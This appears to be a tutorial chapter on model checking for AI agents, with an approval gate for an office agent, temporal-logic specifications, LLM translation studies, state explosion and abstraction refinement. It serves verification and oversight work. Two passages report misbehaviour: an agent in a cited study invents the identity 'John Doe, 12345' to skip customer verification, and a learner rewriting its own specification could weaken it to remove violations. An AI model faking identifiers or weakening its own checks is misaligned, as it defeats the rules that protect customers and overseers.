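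The usual test checks whether the trigger can occur. The engineer gives the model checker the formula G not waiting and hopes that it fails. If it fails, the counterexample is a run in which a message waits, and the engineer can read it to check that this is the intended case. If the formula holds, the progress rule was vacuous. For more complicated formulas, a tool can replace one part at a time with "false" or "true" and check again. If the result stays the same after a replacement that should have made the formula harder to satisfy, the replaced part contributed nothing.

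### Several interventions at once

If several of Schneider's halting monitors watch the same program, together they enforce all their rules. Gates that replace or add actions lack this guarantee, because one gate may react to an action that another has inserted.

Suppose a second gate in the office blocks all requests to the owner once the agent has read the record, to keep confidential details out of them. Each gate works on its own. With both in place, when the agent reads the record and then tries to send a message, the original gate turns the message into a request and the second gate blocks the request, so the message waits forever. The fairness assumption does not prevent this, because the owner never receives a request to grant. If the order of the gates is reversed, the request goes out and breaks the second gate's rule.

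*Verifying Policy Enforcers*, by Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues, studies this problem on Android phones, where small programs called enforcers monitor apps and correct their behaviour. Earlier systems used priorities or rules of thumb to decide which enforcer acts in a conflict, but these do not guarantee that the phone as a whole still behaves properly. The researchers verified sets of enforcers in advance to find out which ones can safely run together, and found incompatibilities among several Android enforcers they checked. For the office, the equivalent step is to include both gates in the product and check soundness, transparency and progress again.

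Even a compatible set of interventions can fail when implemented in software. Riganelli, Micucci and Mariani (2022), in *Non-Functional Testing of Runtime Enforcers in Android*, warn that enforcers that are correct with respect to an abstract model may still cause problems in the real app.

### From a requirement to a formula

Requirements are usually written in ordinary language, and a small slip in translating them into formulas can change what is required. Let *send* mean that a message goes out in the current step. The office rule is then G(read → G(send → approved)). Without the outer G, the formula becomes read → G(send → approved), which checks *read* only in the starting state. Since *read* is 0 there, the formula is vacuously true of every version of the office agent, including the one with no gate. Another natural attempt, G(read → (not send) U approved), is too strong. "Until"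 requires that approval eventually comes, so the formula is violated if the owner never responds, even when the agent sends nothing after the read.

When a formula is too strong, the model checker returns a counterexample that the engineer can inspect, but when it is too weak, the check passes and the error can go unnoticed. An easy precaution is to check each formula against a system that should fail it, such as the ungated agent.

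Language models now do some of this translation. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) tested how well they turn English into PDDL, a formal language for giving planning programs a starting situation and a goal. To check the meaning, the team converted each generated problem and its reference into graphs of objects and facts, added everything the goal implied, and tested whether the graphs matched. Of the problems GPT-4o generated, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right task.

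The survey by Dantas and colleagues called specification the bottleneck, relying on success rates of 24.8% to 34.2% from one benchmark. Newer models do better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on about 60 Planetarium problems with up to two rounds of repair, and 93% to 100% of the results had the right meaning. On problems involving time and numbers, 93% to 100% passed all automatic checks, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. The comparison with the reference is strict, so a mismatch need not be an error. The automatic checks are also weak evidence, because one of them was a language model acting as critic, and it agreed with the human verdict on only 13 of the 24 outputs in a manual audit.

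Translation into temporal logic remains harder. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 LTL formulas, described each one in four English versions, and asked models to recover the formula. Without worked examples, Claude Opus 4.7 produced an equivalent formula in 67.7% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 62.8%. Many of these formulas are far more complex than the office rule, with up to nine nested time operators, and success rates fell as the formulas grew. Some of the failures were due to errors in the English descriptions. When reviewers corrected 29.3% of the machine-written paraphrases, the average success rate rose by about nine percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 48.4% of instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, where it also had to work out which facts the words referred to.

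The difficulty also varies widely between requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), six models translated 15 requirements, and the average single-attempt success rate per requirement ranged from 17% to 100%. Here too, valid syntax does not show that a formula has the right meaning. Of the formulas produced by *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a purpose-built translator, 93.7% were well-formed but only 27.8% were equivalent. The translator also checks whether a formula is satisfiable and non-trivial, and 86.2% of its output passed, so most of the wrong formulas passed too.

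A person therefore still has to confirm what a formula means. Bayat and colleagues' software translates each formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to approve the translation before doing anything else. Similar caution applies when an AI system proposes changes to a specification already in use. Lanotte (2026) points out in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* that a learner free to rewrite its own specification can eliminate violations by weakening that specification. In Lanotte's design, the AI can only propose revisions, while a separate program preserves the parts that the designer has protected and tests each proposal on new data.

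### Single actions and whole tasks

A correctly written formula can still specify the wrong property. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the source of the survey's figures on blocked actions, tested agents on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The agents had to change bookings or orders while following rules, such as verifying the customer's identity first. In some versions of the experiment, a verifier examined each proposed action and sent unacceptable ones back for revision. A run counted as a safe success only if it reached the right final state without breaking any rule.

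The survey's figure of 94% of unsafe actions blocked comes from the shop tasks with one of the two models tested. Even there, safe successes were rare, because a single missed violation makes a run unsafe and the agents rarely found a permitted alternative after a rejection. Many violations involved made-up identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task without establishing that the account belonged to the customer.

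The "verifier tax" is the extra computation that checking requires. Agents with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without. The rate of safe success was already only 0% to 2.6% without a verifier, so blocking could have ruined few tasks that would otherwise have ended well. The verifier mostly failed to turn unsafe successes into safe ones.

The verifier applied its rules turn by turn and kept no lasting record of the run. The shop wants a specification that covers the whole task. The agent must eventually make the change the customer asked for, and every identifier it uses must come from the customer or from an earlier lookup. The first requirement is a liveness property, which rules about single actions can't express. The second requires memory of the run, like the office agent's *read* and *approved* bits.

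This lesson comes from one study of two small models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and the verifier was also a language model. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as "Very Low", their lowest grade. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) provides evidence that blocking need not reduce success. It reports a case in which fixed checks improved both safety and task success. The checks were short Python programs that inspected a call's arguments and the database, and they blocked actions that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete.

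## Why the number of states explodes and what can be done about it

The office agent's three bits give eight states, few enough to list in a table. Each extra bit doubles the number, so n bits give 2ⁿ states. Suppose the model has a *read* bit and an *approved* bit for each of 20 confidential records, plus a single *violation* bit. These 41 bits give up to 2.2 × 10¹² states. A model checker that explores a million states per second would take about 25 days to search them all. With 30 records, it would take about 73,000 years.

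The state counts of components multiply in the same way, so ten components with ten states each have up to 10¹⁰ joint states. The running time of the search is proportional to the size of the graph, and the state explosion problem is that the graph can be exponentially larger than the description the engineer wrote.

### Counting the states of a language model

A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², different strings of five tokens. A computer that checked a billion strings per second would need about a million years to check them all. There are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible strings of a hundred tokens, the length of a short paragraph.

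These numbers are still finite. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats the text in the context window as the state. Each new token leads to a new state, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. A model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens has T + T² + … + Tᴷ states. A toy model with two tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. The researchers trained such a model, fed it every possible string, and recorded the complete table of transition probabilities. For GPT-3, the same table would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries.

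A language model with a finite window and finite numerical precision is therefore a finite-state system. If its tools and files also have limited storage, so is the whole agent, and the verification problem is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always ends with the right answer. Finite precision matters because no algorithm can decide every LTL formula for neural agents whose states are arbitrary real numbers, as Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) prove in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*.

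Decidability helps little in practice if the algorithm has to list 10⁴⁵⁰ strings. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) call the full model impractical and follow only the most likely tokens.

Smaller systems face the same difficulty in principle. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, note that checking LTL formulas on hardware designs is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time. Nobody knows an algorithm for it that avoids exponential time in the worst case. Practical methods succeed because real systems have regularities, and each method relies on a different one.

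### Binary decision diagrams

A model checker can avoid listing states by storing a formula that describes them. For the gated office agent, the formula "not violation" describes all four reachable states. *Symbolic model checking: 10^20 states and beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) turned this idea into a general method. The method stores the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which Randal Bryant had developed in 1986.

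A binary decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one bit at a time in a fixed order and ends in "yes" or "no". Take the office agent without a gate. It can reach every state except (0,0,1) and (0,1,1), because a violation requires that the agent has read the record. A full decision tree for the reachable states tests *violation*, then *read*, then *approved*, and contains seven tests. Two rules shrink it: delete any test whose two branches lead to the same place, and merge identical parts. All four tests of *approved* disappear, and so does the test of *read* on the branch where *violation* is 0. Two tests remain:

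| Test | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *violation* | yes, reachable | go to the test of *read* |
| *read* | no, unreachable | yes, reachable |

A second diagram represents the system's steps, using the state bits before and after each step. The model checker combines the two diagrams to compute the successors of a whole set of states in one operation. For the gated agent, the set of reached states grows from one state to three and then to four, and the search ends when another round adds no new states.

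The savings depend on the order of the tests. Suppose the office has 100 records, and the gate keeps its own log bit for each. The log matches the *read* bits in 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. A diagram that tests each *read* bit right before its log bit needs only 300 tests to describe these states, because once a pair matches, the later tests don't depend on its value. A diagram that tests all the *read* bits first needs more than 10³⁰ tests, because it must have a separate branch for every combination of their 100 values before it tests the first log bit.

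Decision diagrams work well when each bit depends on only a few others and the engineer can place related bits close together. In 1994, Grumberg and Long reported that symbolic methods had verified systems with 10¹⁰⁰ or more states.

Complex arithmetic doesn't have this regularity, and Giacobbe and colleagues name such arithmetic as the main reason hardware engineers moved to other methods. The diagram for the product of two n-bit numbers grows exponentially with n, whatever the order of the bits. A neural network consists almost entirely of arithmetic. In a dense layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so no order keeps related bits together. The attention layers of a language model also multiply activations by one another.

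### Partial-order and symmetry reduction

If ten agents each take one step and the steps don't affect one another, the steps can happen in 3,628,800 orders. Together, these orders pass through 1,024 states, but they all end in the same state. Partial-order reduction explores only one order, which passes through 11 states.

A model checker can safely skip one order of two steps only if both orders lead to the same state and neither step makes the other possible or impossible. The specification must not depend on their order either. Reading the record and sending a message don't meet this last condition, because the specification allows "send, read" but not "read, send". The model checker must also not postpone any component's steps forever, or it could miss a violation in that component.

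Steps of a single language model rarely meet these conditions. If an agent opens file A and then file B, the files are the same as if it had opened B first, but the transcript differs. The network computes its next probabilities from the transcript, so the two orders lead to different states. Steps of two agents with separate transcripts are more likely to meet the conditions. The agents can open different files in either order and reach the same state, as long as neither reads the other's output.

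Symmetry reduction exploits interchangeable components. If ten components with ten states each are identical, the model checker only needs to track how many are in each state. This reduces 10¹⁰ joint states to 92,378. The specification must also treat the components alike, because a rule about one particular component would break the symmetry.

Tokens are not interchangeable, since swapping "approve" and "delete" throughout a text changes what an agent does next. Swapping the activations of two neurons while leaving the weights in place also generally changes the network's output. An engineer can reorder the neurons of a layer, together with their weights, without changing what the network computes, but this produces a second network equivalent to the first. Symmetry can still help outside the network, for example when an office runs ten copies of the same agent with the same instructions.

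### Bounded model checking

In 1999, Armin Biere and colleagues introduced bounded model checking, which looks only for violations within k steps. It translates the search into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether some assignment of 0s and 1s makes a formula true. The formula contains a separate copy of the state's bits for each moment, from s₀ to sₖ:

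Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

Any assignment that makes this formula true describes a run that begins in a starting state, follows the arrows and reaches a violation. For the ungated office agent, no such assignment exists for k = 1, but for k = 2 the solver finds one that describes the run "read, send".

The solver is fast when it can rule out many assignments at once. Whenever a partial assignment fails, the solver identifies which bits caused the failure and excludes every other assignment with the same values for those bits. If a failure depends on only three bits out of a thousand, this excludes an eighth of all assignments.

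With the gate in place, the solver finds no violation for any k, but each answer covers only runs of up to k steps. To prove the invariant this way, the engineer needs a bound k large enough to reach the most distant state. Two steps are enough for the gated office agent, but a system with a 32-bit counter may need more than four billion. Giacobbe and colleagues say the necessary bound is often unrealistically large, and that hardware engineers often accept a bounded result instead.

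Hosseini and colleagues apply the method to small neural agents in simulated reinforcement learning environments. Their networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output 0 for negative ones. A binary variable records which of these two linear rules each unit follows. Each step adds another copy of the network to the constraints. For an agent with 100 such units, the constraints contain 1,000 binary variables after ten steps, and in the worst case the solver has to consider 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Their software first computes a range for each unit's input, which often shows in advance which rule applies. On bounded specifications, it was up to ten times faster than earlier methods.

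A language model has far more units, and its attention layers do not split into linear pieces. Even a successful search over the next ten tokens would prove nothing about the tokens after them.

### Induction over steps

Induction also avoids the bound on run length here, as it did for the gated office agent. The solver checks that the condition holds at the start and that no single step breaks it, so the formula needs only two copies of the state. For the gated agent, the condition "not violation" passes both checks.

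The method often fails at first even when the condition is true. In the office example with the gate's separate *logged* bit, every route to the record sets that bit after the repair, but the solver still reports a problem. It reports that a message sent from a state with *read* = 1, *approved* = 0 and *logged* = 0 causes a violation. No run reaches this state, but the one-step test covers all states without a violation, including unreachable ones. The engineer has to strengthen the condition to "no violation, and if *read* is 1 then *logged* is 1", which passes.

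IC3, an algorithm that Aaron Bradley published in 2011, finds such additions automatically. It maintains a series of sets. Set i contains every state reachable within i steps and possibly others. When the one-step test finds a troublesome state, IC3 checks whether any state in the previous set has a step into it. If none does, IC3 excludes the troublesome state and tries to exclude similar ones too. In the office, it can drop *approved* from the description of the troublesome state and exclude every state with *read* = 1 and *logged* = 0. If there is a step into the troublesome state, IC3 traces back further and either excludes the earlier states or finds a real counterexample. The proof is complete when two neighbouring sets are equal, because no step then leads out of the set.

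IC3 works well when a few short conditions separate the reachable states from the dangerous ones. A small example from Hosseini and colleagues shows that such conditions can exist for a neural network. At each step, the network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1. One unit computes y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and another y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The output z starts at 0, and its new value at each step is ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + the old z). Since y₁ is never larger than y₂, z is 0 after any step that starts with z at 0, so it is always 0.

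The same example shows how easily a tool can miss the proof. If the tool tracks only the range of each unit, it finds that y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2. These ranges allow y₁ − y₂ to be 1 at every step, so the upper limit for z rises by 1 each time. The ranges omit the fact that both units depend on the same inputs. In a dense layer, all units share the same inputs, and a proof may have to account for thousands of the resulting relationships between units. A short condition may not exist for such a proof, whereas the condition for the repaired gate is short and doesn't involve the network.

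### Checking components separately

Another way to avoid the product is never to build it. In assume-guarantee reasoning, which Grumberg and Long trace to Pnueli, the engineer proves two separate statements:

- Whenever the rest of the system satisfies p, the system containing component M satisfies q.
- Component M′ satisfies p in any surroundings.

Together they imply that M and M′ combined satisfy q. In the office, p could be "every route to the record sets *logged*" and q "no violation". The engineer checks the gate assuming p, and checks whether the file system satisfies p without modelling the gate. If the engineer can divide a system of ten components with ten states each in this way, the model checker handles ten small problems instead of one with 10¹⁰ states.

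Grumberg and Long justify the rule by ordering models by their behaviour. As with the office gate, adding a component can only remove behaviour, so a requirement on all runs still holds after the combination. A requirement that something remain possible may fail, as when approval is possible in a model of the owner alone but a second gate then blocks all requests. Grumberg and Long therefore leave the operator E out of their logic. They used the method to verify a simple controller for a computer processor.

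The method needs components with narrow interfaces. The boundary between a network and its tools is a better place to split than the boundary between two layers, because only text and tool calls cross it. At a boundary between layers, p would have to describe thousands of activations precisely enough to prove something about the output. For long agent plans, Dantas and colleagues suggest contracts between segments, where each segment assumes certain conditions at its start and guarantees others at its end. They list such contracts as an open problem when the agent creates the segments as it goes.

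### Neural networks as proof certificates

Some recent progress in the algorithms comes from using neural networks to find proofs. *Neural Model Checking* does this for LTL formulas on hardware. The network represents a certificate, which *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) defines as a function that, once constructed, proves that the system meets its specification.

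The certificate rules out the runs that LTL model checking searches for, which pass through accepting states of the product infinitely often. It assigns a whole number, 0 or higher, to each state of the product. The number never rises along a step, and it falls with every step out of an accepting state. Because it can't fall forever, no such run exists, and the specification holds. In an example from Giacobbe and colleagues, a buffer repeatedly fills up and empties. The certificate that proves the buffer becomes full again and again essentially counts the steps left until it is full.

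The software trains a small network on random runs of the circuit until the numbers meet the two conditions on those runs. A solver then checks the conditions for every possible step. If it finds a step that breaks them, the software adds that step to the training data and trains the network again. A badly trained network can make this take longer, but it can't produce a false proof because the solver checks every possible step.

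Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 194 verification tasks from ten hardware designs, with a limit of five hours per task. Their networks had two hidden layers, with 8 and 5 neurons. The method completed 93% of the tasks, compared with 80% for the leading commercial tool and 60% and 29% for two academic tools. On one design, however, training got stuck and the method solved none of the ten tasks, while the commercial tool solved them all.

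The networks in this experiment were tiny and helped to verify circuits, so the result is no evidence that a model checker can handle a large network as the system being verified. Language models can also assist with abstraction, the remaining classical remedy, which replaces the model of the system with a smaller one. In *NeuroAbs* (2026), GPT-4o mini proposes simplified circuit descriptions, and a solver checks that each one keeps every behaviour of the original.

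### What verified agent systems have handled

In their survey of language-model agents, Dantas and colleagues found that verified systems handled plans of 5 to 30 actions. Software engineering tasks can require more than 100 actions, and none of the 38 studies showed model checking at that scale. According to the survey, this is because the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and a model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at each step.

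The range is only a rough guide, because the survey attributes it to different studies in different places. One of the survey's lists includes runtime monitors such as Agent-C. When a monitor follows the run with a finite automaton, the time it needs per action does not grow as the run gets longer.

The growth also depends on what the engineer puts into the state. With four possible actions, the office agent has about 10¹⁸ different sequences of 30 actions. A model that stored the whole sequence would have at least that many states, but the gated office model has four reachable states however long the agent runs, because its bits store only the information needed for the rule.

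AgentProof, one of the tools in the survey, also keeps the number of states small. It checks workflow graphs, which specify in advance the order in which an agent's steps may occur. It combines the graph with a small automaton for the rule being checked and finishes in under a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. In a test on 18 workflows, 55% failed a rule about human approval. The method needs a complete graph before the agent starts, but most deployed agents choose their next action as they go. To cover such an agent, the engineer has to write a model that allows every action the agent might choose, as the office model does.

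## When a result about a simplified model holds for the real system

The office model leaves out message texts, the conversation and the network, so a proof about it matters only if it also holds for an office that has all of these. If the engineer merges states and keeps every step between them, anything proved about all runs of the model also holds for the detailed system. But if the model omits something the agent can do, the proof may not hold, and the model checker's output looks the same in both cases.

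### Merging states

The standard way to merge states is existential abstraction, which Clarke, Grumberg and Long developed for programs and circuits in *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994). It starts from a detailed model, called the concrete model, and a function h that assigns every concrete state to a group. Each group becomes one state of the abstract model.

- A group is a starting state if it contains at least one concrete starting state.
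- There is a step from group a to group b if at least one concrete state in a has a step to a concrete state in b. In symbols, a → b if there are states s and t with h(s) = a, h(t) = b and s → t.

The function must also respect the labels, which means that all states in a group agree on every basic fact that the formula mentions.

If we merge green and yellow in the traffic light example into a group called *go*, the abstract light has three steps. It can move from red to *go* because red changes to green, stay in *go* because green changes to yellow, and move from *go* to red because yellow changes to red. A formula about this model may mention "red", since the light is not red in either state of the group, but it may not mention "green", which is true in one state and false in the other.

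A group can be very large, such as all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by some m. In the 1994 paper, Clarke and colleagues used remainders to verify a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, which decision diagrams cannot handle on their own. They kept one factor exact, because its bits control the circuit's steps, and reduced the other factor and the result to their remainders. They did this for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. Each number below 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 32 = 110,880 has a different combination of these five remainders. A 16-bit result is always below 65,536, so a result with the right remainders is correct. The checks took less than half an hour on a workstation of the time.

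The specification allowed the circuit to report an overflow instead of a result, so a circuit that always reported an overflow would have passed. To rule this out, the researchers made a second abstraction that keeps only each number's bit length. That is enough to show that the circuit reports no overflow when the factors are clearly small enough.

### Why proofs carry over

The argument relies on a relation called simulation. An abstract model simulates a concrete one if there is a way to pair concrete states with abstract states that meets three conditions:

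- The two states in a pair have the same labels.
- Every concrete starting state has an abstract starting state as a partner.
- If s and a are partners and s has a step to s′, then a has a step to some partner of s′.

Pairing each concrete state s with its group h(s) meets all three, because existential abstraction puts in every step that the third condition requires.

Suppose an LTL formula f holds on every run of the abstract model, and take any concrete run s₀, s₁, s₂, … The sequence h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … is a run of the abstract model, since it begins in a starting state and each of its steps is a transition of that model. It has the same labels as the concrete run at every position, and f depends only on labels, so f holds on the concrete run too. This is true of every concrete run, so the concrete model satisfies f.

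The theorem also covers the branching formulas in ACTL*. This is a fragment of CTL*, the logic that contains both LTL and CTL. ACTL* formulas use A ("on all runs") but never E ("on some run"), and they apply "not" only to basic facts. Without the restriction on "not", a formula could express E using A, because "not on all runs" means the same as "on some run not".

The proof for ACTL* shows by induction on the length of the formula that any formula true in h(s) is also true in s. For basic facts and their negations, this follows from the labels, and for formulas built with "and" or "or", it follows from their parts. If A f is true in h(s), then f holds on every abstract run from h(s), including the image of any concrete run from s. The operators X and U, and the others that ACTL* allows, require only that certain shorter formulas be true at certain positions. By the induction hypothesis,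 a shorter formula true at a position of the image is also true at the same position of the concrete run, so f holds on the concrete run too.

For the traffic light, the formula AG AF not red means that whatever state the light reaches, it will eventually be not red. The formula holds in the abstract model because the only step from red leads to *go*. By the theorem, it also holds for the real light, which has three colours.

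Clarke and colleagues used the same theorem to verify a processor circuit with 64 registers of 64 bits each, which has more than 4,000 bits of state and over 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. To check an addition, they named the two source registers and the destination register and grouped all the others together. They also reduced the content of each register to four possibilities: the first number, the second number, their sum, or anything else. The names stand for arbitrary registers and numbers, so a single check covers all of them. That check took just under six and a half hours. The largest such circuit that Burch, Clarke and Long verified in 1991 had 8 registers of 32 bits each.

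The circuit is too large for a tool to build the concrete model and then merge its states, so the researchers computed the abstract model directly from the program text, abstracting each operation separately. This discards information about how the results of different operations depend on each other, which can add steps that exact merging would not produce. It never removes a step, so the theorem still applies.

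### What does not carry over

The converse of the theorem is false. The real traffic light satisfies AG AF red, meaning it is always eventually red, but the abstract light does not. The abstract light can follow the run red, *go*, *go*, *go* and so on forever, whereas the real light leaves green and yellow after two steps. This run is a spurious counterexample, a violation that exists only in the abstract model. Veith uses this pair of formulas in *Branching Time Model Checking and Abstraction* to show that an abstraction can be good enough for one property and too coarse for another.

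Formulas that require only that some run with a given property exists don't carry over either. EG not red, which means that the light can avoid red forever, is true in the *go* state of the abstract model but false for the real light. The office agent's model also satisfies such a formula, AG EF approved, which means that approval always remains possible. But this is true only because the agent in the model may ask for approval at any time, and a real network might never ask. The proof that *violation* stays 0 does carry over to such a network, provided its actions are among the four in the model and have the effects the model gives them.

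Clarke and colleagues point out that a proof of freedom from deadlock has the same problem. To establish it with an abstract model, the engineer has to prove the stronger property that the system makes progress on every run. According to a footnote, one of the three researchers prefers the stronger property anyway, because it guarantees that the system will do something useful, not just that it could.

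To preserve all of CTL*, the abstract model must have no extra behaviour. Bisimulation adds the reverse conditions to simulation. If s and a are partners and a has a step to a′, then s must have a step to some partner of a′. Every abstract starting state must also have a concrete partner. Bisimilar models satisfy the same CTL* formulas. A model of the office agent that stores the whole transcript but still allows all four actions at every step is bisimilar to the three-bit model. The merged traffic light is not bisimilar to the real one, because a yellow light has no step that matches the step from *go* to *go*.

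Two models can simulate each other without being bisimilar, as a pair of small models in Veith's lecture shows. Suppose the owner of one office can grant or refuse any pending request. In a second office, a request may also reach a busy owner who can only refuse. Each office simulates the other, because an owner who can do both can match the busy owner's refusal. But only the first office satisfies the formula "whenever a request is pending, the owner can still grant it".

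Bisimulation is a demanding condition, and Clarke and colleagues found that abstractions that meet it usually save little. A less demanding approach distinguishes two kinds of abstract step:

- A may step from group a to group b exists if some concrete state in a has a step into b. These are the steps of existential abstraction.
- A must step exists if every concrete state in a has a step into b.

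For the traffic light, the step from red to *go* is both a may step and a must step. The two steps out of *go* are only may steps, because green cannot change to red and yellow cannot change to green. The model checker follows may steps when it evaluates A and must steps when it evaluates E. Any CTL* formula that is true in the abstract model is then true in the concrete one, as Grumberg explains in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*. If neither the formula nor its negation is true in the abstract model, the result is "unknown", and the engineer needs a more detailed model.

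The real light can reach red from green or yellow, but checking this on the abstract model gives "unknown" because *go* has no must steps. *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking*, by Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik, relaxes the definition to allow a must step from a to b if every concrete state in a can reach b after finitely many steps within a. The step from *go* to red then qualifies, because green reaches red through yellow. Under this definition, results for formulas containing "next" no longer carry over to the real system. However, the method can answer questions that no finite number of ordinary refinements would settle, such as whether a program that keeps subtracting 1 from an arbitrarily large number can reach 0.

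### The direction of the error

An over-approximation has every behaviour of the real system and possibly others. An under-approximation has only behaviours of the real system, though it may lack some of them. Nejati and colleagues summarise what each preserves, and the table adds the other two cases.

| Model | A property of all runs holds in the model | The model checker finds a counterexample | A property of some run holds in the model |
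|---|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | It holds in the real system | It may be spurious | It may be false in the real system |
| Under-approximation | It may be false in the real system | It is real | It holds in the real system |
| Neither | Nothing follows without a further argument | Nothing follows without a further argument | Nothing follows without a further argument |
| Bisimilar to the real system | It holds in the real system | It is real | It holds in the real system |

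Existential abstraction produces over-approximations. Bounded model checking searches an under-approximation, since it looks only at the first k steps, as does testing. A hand-written model is often neither, because it leaves out some things the real system can do and includes others it cannot.

A variant of the office agent shows both kinds of error. In the office so far, the owner's approval covers every later message. Suppose instead that the owner approves one particular text and that the agent can edit the draft afterwards. A message is now a violation unless its text is the one the owner approved. If the model begins just after the agent has read the record, four states are enough:

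- *unapproved*: there is no approval;
- *current*: there is an approval, and the draft is the approved text;
- *stale*: there is an approval, but the draft differs from the approved text;
- *violation*: a forbidden message has gone out.

The original gate checks only whether an approval exists. A repaired gate also cancels the approval whenever the agent edits the draft. Both gates turn a message without approval into a request, and granting a request always leads to *current*.

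| State | Edit, original gate | Edit, repaired gate | Send, either gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *unapproved* | *unapproved* | *unapproved* | *unapproved* or *current* |
| *current* | *stale* | *unapproved* | *current* |
| *stale* | *stale* or *current* | *unapproved* | ***violation*** |

Suppose an engineer writes this model by hand and forgets that the agent can edit. Without the "edit" action, no run reaches *stale*, so the search of the original gate finds only *unapproved* and *current*, and the model checker reports that no violation is possible. In the real office, the agent can ask for approval, receive it, edit the text and send it. The proof is correct for the model but does not carry over to the real office, because the model is an under-approximation.

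The preservation theorem does not rule out this mistake, because it relates the abstract model to the concrete model, and here the concrete model itself is wrong. Only someone who knows what the agent can do in the real office can notice that an action is missing. If the engineer isn't sure whether the agent can do something, it is safer to include the action. For properties of all runs, a missing action can lead to a false proof, while an unnecessary one can at worst cause a spurious counterexample, which the engineer can inspect.

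### Refining a model that is too coarse

The opposite error, rejecting a correct gate, can occur with the repaired gate. With this gate, an edit always leads to *unapproved*, so no run reaches *stale*. Suppose the engineer includes editing but makes the model smaller by dropping the information about which text the owner approved. This merges *current* and *stale* into a single state, *approved*. Sending from *stale* leads to *violation*, and existential abstraction keeps that step even though *stale* is unreachable, so the abstract model has a step from *approved* to *violation*. The model checker therefore rejects the gate and returns the counterexample "ask, send".

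The engineer tests the counterexample by replaying it on the four-state model. Asking leads from *unapproved* to *current*, where sending is allowed, so the violation doesn't occur. The simplified model merges *current* and *stale* into *approved*, which lets the counterexample enter as *current* and leave as *stale*. Splitting *approved* back into these two states removes the counterexample. The next search reaches only *unapproved* and *current* and proves the gate correct.

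Here the split only restores the four states, but the model is still much smaller than one that stores the texts. With 1,000 possible texts, there are a million combinations of a draft and an approved text. *Current* covers the 1,000 in which the two match, and *stale* covers the other 999,000. The model can leave out everything else about the texts because the rule only checks whether they match.

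A spurious counterexample is no evidence that the gate is correct. With the original gate, the merged model also yields "ask, send" first, which is spurious for the same reason. After the split, the model checker finds the real counterexample, "ask, edit, send".

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated this procedure. Their tool repeats four steps:

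1. Check the formula on the abstract model. If it holds, stop, because it also holds in the concrete model.
2. If there is a counterexample, replay it. Start with the concrete starting states in its first group, compute which of their successors lie in the second group, and continue in this way.
3. If the replay reaches the end, report the counterexample as real and stop.
4. If the replay runs out of states, split the group in which it got stuck and return to the first step.

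In the group where the replay gets stuck, Grumberg distinguishes dead-end states from bad states. The replay reaches the dead-end states, but they have no step into the next group. The bad states have such a step, but the replay does not reach them. In the office, *current* is the dead end and *stale* is the bad state. The split has to separate the two kinds. If the group also contains states that are neither, finding the split that creates the fewest new groups is NP-hard, so the tool uses a faster method that may create more groups than necessary.

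A counterexample to a liveness property contains a loop, which the tool has to unroll. For the traffic light, the counterexample to AG AF red is the run that stays in *go* forever. The replay moves from red to green and then to yellow, where it gets stuck because yellow changes only to red. Separating green from yellow restores the original light, and the formula holds. A real loop may be longer than the abstract one, but unrolling the abstract loop a limited number of times is always enough to find out whether a real one exists. The limit depends on the size of the smallest group of states in the loop.

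If the concrete model is finite, the procedure always ends for formulas whose counterexamples are paths or loops, because the tool can split groups only until each contains a single state. In the worst case, it reaches the full model. To make this less likely, the tool starts by grouping states according to which conditions in the program and the formula they satisfy. For two variables x and y with values from 0 to 2 and the conditions x < y, x = y and y = 2, this reduces nine combinations to five groups. In the office, the definition of a violation compares the draft with the approved text, so this method would have put *current* and *stale* in different groups from the start.

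Clarke and colleagues tested the tool on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 latches (circuit elements that each store one bit). Two leading model checkers had failed to verify the design. The new tool abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, refined the model three times and found a previously unknown bug. But Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified the design by hand, from about 61,500 lines of code to about 10,600. The theorem covers the tool's abstractions but not the manual simplification, which needs its own justification.

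### Merging the states of a Markov chain

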